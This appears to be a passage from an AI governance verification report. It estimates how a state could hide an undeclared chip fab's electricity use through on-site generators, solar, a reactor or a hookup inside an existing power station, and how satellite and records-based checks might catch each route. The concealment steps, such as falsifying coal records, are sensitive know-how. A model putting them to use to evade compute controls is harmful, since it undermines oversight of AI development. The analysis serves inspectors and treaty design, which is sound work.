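xAI's turbines in Memphis provide a rough check on these numbers. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a *TIME* article on a study that used NASA data and found 3% more NO2 after xAI arrived. The weather can easily change NO2 by more than that from one year to the next. The researchers also knew where to look and when the turbines had started.

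CO2 is a worse clue, because the air already contains over 400 parts per million of it. A single reading from NASA's OCO-2 satellite has an error of about 0.5 parts per million, more than twice what the large fab would add. Satellites with pixels of 30 to 60 m have recorded CO2 plumes from coal-fired power stations, but those plants typically emit several million tonnes a year.

Even a fab that buys its electricity emits NOx. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects up to 748 US tons a year from the four Clay fabs, including 630 from process tools and the burners that clean their exhaust. Scaling by load gives up to 19 tonnes a year for the medium fab. Adding turbines with catalysts would raise this by about 60%, and even someone measuring the air at the fence would probably not notice the increase.

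### Diesel, fuel cells, sunlight and a reactor

Diesel engines are about as efficient as gas turbines. The medium fab would burn 300,000 litres a day, or ten road tankers, and emit nearly 0.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year. A month's reserve would fill a tank 30 m across and 13 m high. Engines and fuel are available in almost every country, and the small fab would need only one tanker a day, about what a busy filling station receives. At $0.80 a litre, the small fab's fuel would cost roughly $9 million a year, far less than the value of several hundred thousand AI chips.

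Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit almost no NOx, and they run quietly. At 55% efficiency, the medium fab would need about 220,000 m³ of gas a day. Fuel cells for 50 MW might cost about 285 billion won, or $200 million, based on the 455.8 billion won price that Asia Business Daily reports for two 40 MW plants in South Korea. Few companies make fuel cells at this scale, and the cells wear out after several years, so a violator would depend on a supplier that could identify it.

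Solar panels need no fuel, but they take up a lot of land. In a sunny country, panels average about 20% of their rated output, so a fab drawing 50 MW would need 250 MW of them. Battery losses and short winter days might raise the requirement to 400 MW, which would cover about 8 km². The fab would also need 800 MWh of batteries to get through a 16-hour night, and several times as much to get through a run of cloudy days. By comparison, the 4 MW of rooftop panels that Micron plans at Clay would supply about 0.03% of that site's electricity.

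Solar panels are visible in free satellite images, and their area puts an upper limit on the load they can support. But a solar farm looks innocent, and one that also sold power to the grid would give an analyst little reason to suspect the building next to it.

A small reactor would produce no exhaust. At 33% efficiency it would generate 150 MW of heat to deliver 50 MW of electricity, and would need only about a tonne of enriched uranium a year. Russia already runs a floating power station with two small reactors that can supply 70 MW to the Arctic port of Pevek. But states without nuclear weapons have promised to declare their reactors to international inspectors, so most violators would have to break a second treaty to hide their breach of the first. A nuclear-armed state has no such general duty, and could plausibly power a fab with a reactor on a naval base.

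### A fab beside an existing power station

The cheapest way to hide a fab's power use may be to draw the power from a station that somebody else has already declared. A violator could connect the fab inside the station's fence, ahead of the meter that records the station's supply to the grid. The station already has fuel deliveries, hot stacks, cooling towers and guards, and may have hundreds of megawatts to spare.

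Power stations use some of their own output for pumps, fans and coal mills. Suppose a coal-fired station generates 1,000 MW and uses 70 MW itself:

| Fab inside the fence | Output that never reaches the grid | Extra coal burned per MWh sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| Small, 5 MW | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Medium, 50 MW | 12% | 6% |
| Large, 200 MW | 27% | 27% |

The station's accounts would not reveal the small fab. The medium one would make the station look badly run, but that is not unusual, and changes in coal quality could hide part of the difference. To hide the large fab, the operator would have to falsify the coal delivery records or the generator readings.

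The fab's heat would also be hard to pick out. A 1,000 MW coal station sends about 1,300 MW of heat to its cooling towers or a river, roughly thirty times what the medium fab sends to its own towers. Night-time images would show a bright industrial site both before and after the fab was built.

The location has some drawbacks for chipmaking. Turbines and coal mills shake the ground, and lithography machines tolerate very little vibration, so the fab would need deep foundations and some distance from the turbine hall. Coal dust would build up in its air filters. The power supply would be fairly reliable if the station had several generating units, since the grid could feed power back through the same switchyard if one failed.

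Searchers would do best to look for the fab building. Large power stations are well known, and most countries have at most a few hundred, so an analyst could compare old and new daylight images of each one and try to identify the purpose of any new windowless hall. Inspectors could then check the cables that leave the station before its export meter.

### Which fabs gain by leaving the grid?

On-site generation would mostly hide the small fab's load, but the gain is small because ordinary electricity records were already unlikely to expose it. It would also keep inspectors with their own sealed meters from noticing a missing 5 MW. Two running gas engines, with two spares, would supply that power. Many hospitals, greenhouses and heating plants have engines of this size, and the exhaust would warm a Landsat pixel by less than 0.1 °C. An image at 3.5 m resolution would show the exhaust clearly,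 but only if someone had already chosen to photograph that site.

If a medium fab generates its own power, its energy use appears in the gas company's records instead of the electricity company's, and a state that can falsify one set can usually falsify the other. A medium fab on the grid has a substation that resembles many others and cooling towers that Landsat can't detect, but on-site generation adds stacks that Landsat could detect unless the operator recovers the heat. An agreement could close much of the gap in electricity records by requiring states to declare large gas and diesel customers, and every set of generators above 2 MW that runs for more than a few hundred hours a year.

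The large fab would be easier to find. With spares, it would need about 300 MW of generators, the capacity of a substantial power station, but would sell no electricity. It would release about 500 MW of heat and burn 1.2 million m³ of gas a day, and its emissions might show up in a year of NO2 data. Adding a steam turbine that runs on exhaust heat could cut fuel use by about a quarter but would require more cooling towers. An operator with a choice would do better to connect a large fab to the grid and present it as another kind of facility.
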